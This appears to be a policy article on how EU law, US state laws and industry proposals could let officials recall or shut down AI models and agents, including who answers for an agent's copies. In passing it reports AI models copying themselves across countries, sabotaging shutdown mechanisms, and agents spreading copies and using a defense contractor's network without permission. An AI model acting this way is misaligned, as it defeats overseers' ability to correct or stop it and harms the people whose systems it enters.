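Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe and legal. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority evaluates an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the act, it must order the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Operators include providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so the authority could send its order directly to the firm that uses the payments agent.

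This power depends on a breach of the act, and most AI systems have few duties to breach. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, from when the act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices doesn't clearly belong to any of these areas. If an authority discovered that the agent was paying false invoices, it might still have no breach on which to base a recall. Requiring a breach protects developers from officials who simply dislike a product, but it can also leave authorities unable to recall a harmful agent.

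The Commission's power over general-purpose models is broader but less direct. Before asking a provider to withdraw or recall a model, it may negotiate and make the provider's promises binding instead. Fines can back up the request. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that they can reach 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion.

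The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the provider's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the evidence. The 21-day minimum doesn't apply to urgent measures, but the Commission must still identify an apparent breach of a published law, which the US government did not do when it ordered foreigners off Fable.

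#### Which authority gives the order

The July amendment gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. According to the Commission's *Article 75*, the office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. But it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same company.

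Suppose the payments agent's developer had trained its own model and the act's rules applied to the agent. The AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the firm, so a complete recall might need orders from both. If the national authority suspected the developer of a breach, it could ask the AI Office to investigate, but the office would have up to four months to say whether it would. By comparison, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three countries in under three hours in Palisade's test. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative, which should be faster.

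The office can search for copies as well as order their removal, so an inspector might find a copy of the payments agent that everyone at the firm had forgotten. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lists the office's powers to enter an operator's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs an inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive.

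#### When the powers apply

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Start of enforcement | August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | December 2, 2026 |
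| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission can already act against a new general-purpose model, but until December 2027 no authority can recall a hiring system for breaking the high-risk rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it afterward. A company could therefore keep an unmodified older system running indefinitely without complying with them.

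Modifying a system can also change who is responsible for it. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider may stop counting as the system's provider once another company has made it high-risk. The first provider usually still has to supply documents and technical access. But to recall the modified version, officials have to find the company that modified it, because an order to the original developer wouldn't be enough.

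### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *How to Count AIs* notes that these developers must also assess and reduce the risk that a model will evade its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

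None of these duties gives officials the power to recall a model, but the reports could help someone else stop one. If a 72-hour deadline had started when OpenAI began stopping its agents on July 19, officials would have had a report by July 22, a week before OpenAI found the last checkpoint. A 15-day deadline would have expired on August 3, by which time the shutdown was over.

A state could go further and require developers to be able to shut their models down, but the law would have to specify which copies. If it covered only copies the developer controls, developers could easily comply for hosted models, but the requirement would have little effect on open-weight ones. Developers could not comply with a requirement to shut down every copy once strangers had downloaded the weights, so such a law would in effect ban open-weight releases.

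| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | Any operator, including a deployer | Fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the act | Covered if officials can find an operator responsible for them |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The model's provider | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Covered only as far as the provider can get others to cooperate |
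| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large AI developers | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents; undergo audits in Illinois | Not covered by these duties |

### Proposals for a power to stop models

Several AI companies say they want the American government to have more power over their models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to "block or deter" the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. It also warned against giving regulators overly broad powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. The government could keep a model that failed its tests off the market or reverse its deployment. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would let an evaluator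 test a model but not block it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, released in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to slow development of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

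Blocking training is easier than revoking a model, because no customer has a copy yet and no business depends on it. But the government would have to judge the danger before anyone could test the finished model. It would still need a way to withdraw a model whose dangers appeared only after release, as Anthropic recognized in its June proposal.

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Two writers had raised a similar concern about Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls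 Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

The concern is reasonable. A company that is ahead benefits if everyone has to slow down, and it can afford audits that might ruin a smaller competitor. Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example on safety works better when the company is in the lead, so he has a principled reason as well as a commercial one to want to stay ahead.

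Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should generally remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a weak federal law that overrode state laws and limited its liability. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on both points but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

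The capture argument applies more to who designs the tests than to whether the government should have the power. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that policymakers still had to create most of what OpenAI's plan depended on, including the risk thresholds and the testing organizations. If the companies chose both, they could influence every later decision to block a model. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process, which would at least make those choices public.

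### Which instance, and who answers for it

An order to stop an agent has to define the agent. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. The Claude app offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agents have been using a defense contractor's network. The user asks Claude to investigate, and Claude reports that an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. No one claims that agent, and some of the others no longer exist.

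The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which means connecting each action to a responsible human so that officials know whom to notify or sue, from "thick" identity, which means working out which instances act together as one agent with shared goals. An order that covers one instance might leave seventeen others continuing the same work, while one that covers every instance of the model would stop thousands of customers' agents that had done nothing wrong. The article points out that SB 53 doesn't specify how to decide which part of a system evaded control when the system includes millions of instances.

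Whether an order stops one instance or every copy could affect whether an agent resists it. *How to Count AIs* cites a Palisade experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Some models may therefore resist less if an order leaves other instances running, but such an order also achieves less.

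For most revocations, thin identity is more urgent. The payments agent's developer can contact the firm without knowing whether the agent's three instances share goals. Thick identity becomes important when copies work with little supervision and penalizing a human wouldn't change what they do. Some legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, think the law only needs to divide responsibility among humans. *How to Count AIs* replies that agents increasingly make decisions no human reviews, so the law will also have to act on the agents themselves.

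#### The algorithmic corporation

The article's remedy is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Every legally valid action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Officials could trace any certified action to the owner. They could also cancel the certificate, and services that checked it would then refuse all of the A-corp's agents.

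According to the article, A-corps should solve the problem of thick identity over time. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and an A-corp would hold both. A managing agent would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since any other agent might waste or steal the resources. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would run out of money. Those that survived would behave more like single agents, which fines and lawsuits could influence.

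Build 3847.20b is a hard test of this idea. If it had a certificate, officials could identify its owner and stop the A-corp. If it didn't, the law would treat any contract it signed as invalid, but the defense contractor's network wouldn't check for a certificate before letting it connect. Its name wouldn't help much either, because any agent can call itself Claude. Voluntary adoption would not be enough, according to the A-corp paper, which discusses making A-corps mandatory, but an agent that nobody admits to running is the least likely to comply.

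A mandatory system could still hinder such an agent. If banks and cloud companies refused agents without certificates, an unclaimed instance couldn't easily pay for its own server. But it could run on a hacked server, as the worm did in Guan and colleagues' experiment. The argument that agents need an A-corp's resources doesn't apply to an agent that can steal them. An owner could also be someone with no money who had agreed to lend their name, so officials would need to check owners as carefully as certificates.

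### Copies abroad and hosting companies

EU officials can order a recall on the EU market and inspect premises inside the EU. They couldn't enter a data center in Canada, even if a copy there served European customers. The US order on Fable had worldwide effect because the companies that controlled the servers were American. Officials would need a foreign government's help to withdraw a copy on a foreign company's server.

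Hosting companies can often stop a copy faster than its developer can. But the AI Act's list of operators doesn't mention companies that only rent out machines, though a site that distributes complete AI systems might count as a distributor. Lawmakers could require hosting companies to stop a specific instance when they receive a valid order, and to know who is renting each machine. *How to Count AIs* compares thin identity to the rules that make banks verify their customers, and the comparison works well for cloud companies. These checks would cost small hosting companies more in proportion to their size and reduce customers' privacy. They also wouldn't identify whoever was using a hacked machine. Officials might need a court's permission to act on such a machine, as they did to clean botnet victims' computers.

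### Appeals and the cost of mistakes

An authority that recalls an AI system under Article 79 of the EU AI Act must tell the Commission and the other EU countries, and pass on the operator's arguments. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for practices the act bans, the recall is considered justified. The operator also has procedural rights under the EU's general product rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes a passage of the act that extends those rights to providers of general-purpose models.

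Advance notice gives a company a chance to correct an official's mistake, but also time to seek a court order, as DigiCert's customer did. A person running an unlicensed agent could use that time to copy it elsewhere. Officials could reduce this problem by suspending the agent first and holding a hearing before making the suspension permanent.

The cost of a wrongful order would fall mainly on people who had no part in it. If the firm with the payments agent missed 300 invoices and owed a late fee of $40 on each, it would lose $12,000, and its suppliers would be paid late. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can make an operator that has broken the act pay the full cost of the investigation. The article doesn't provide compensation for an operator that turns out to have obeyed the act, which would have to seek it under other law.

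If governments promised full compensation, officials might hesitate in a real emergency for fear of an enormous bill. But if a mistaken order costs the government nothing, officials have less reason to check their evidence. A compromise would be to repay customers' direct losses, such as the firm's late fees, but not the developer's lost sales. The firm didn't design the agent and couldn't have prevented the order, while the developer can at least prepare for one and insure against it.
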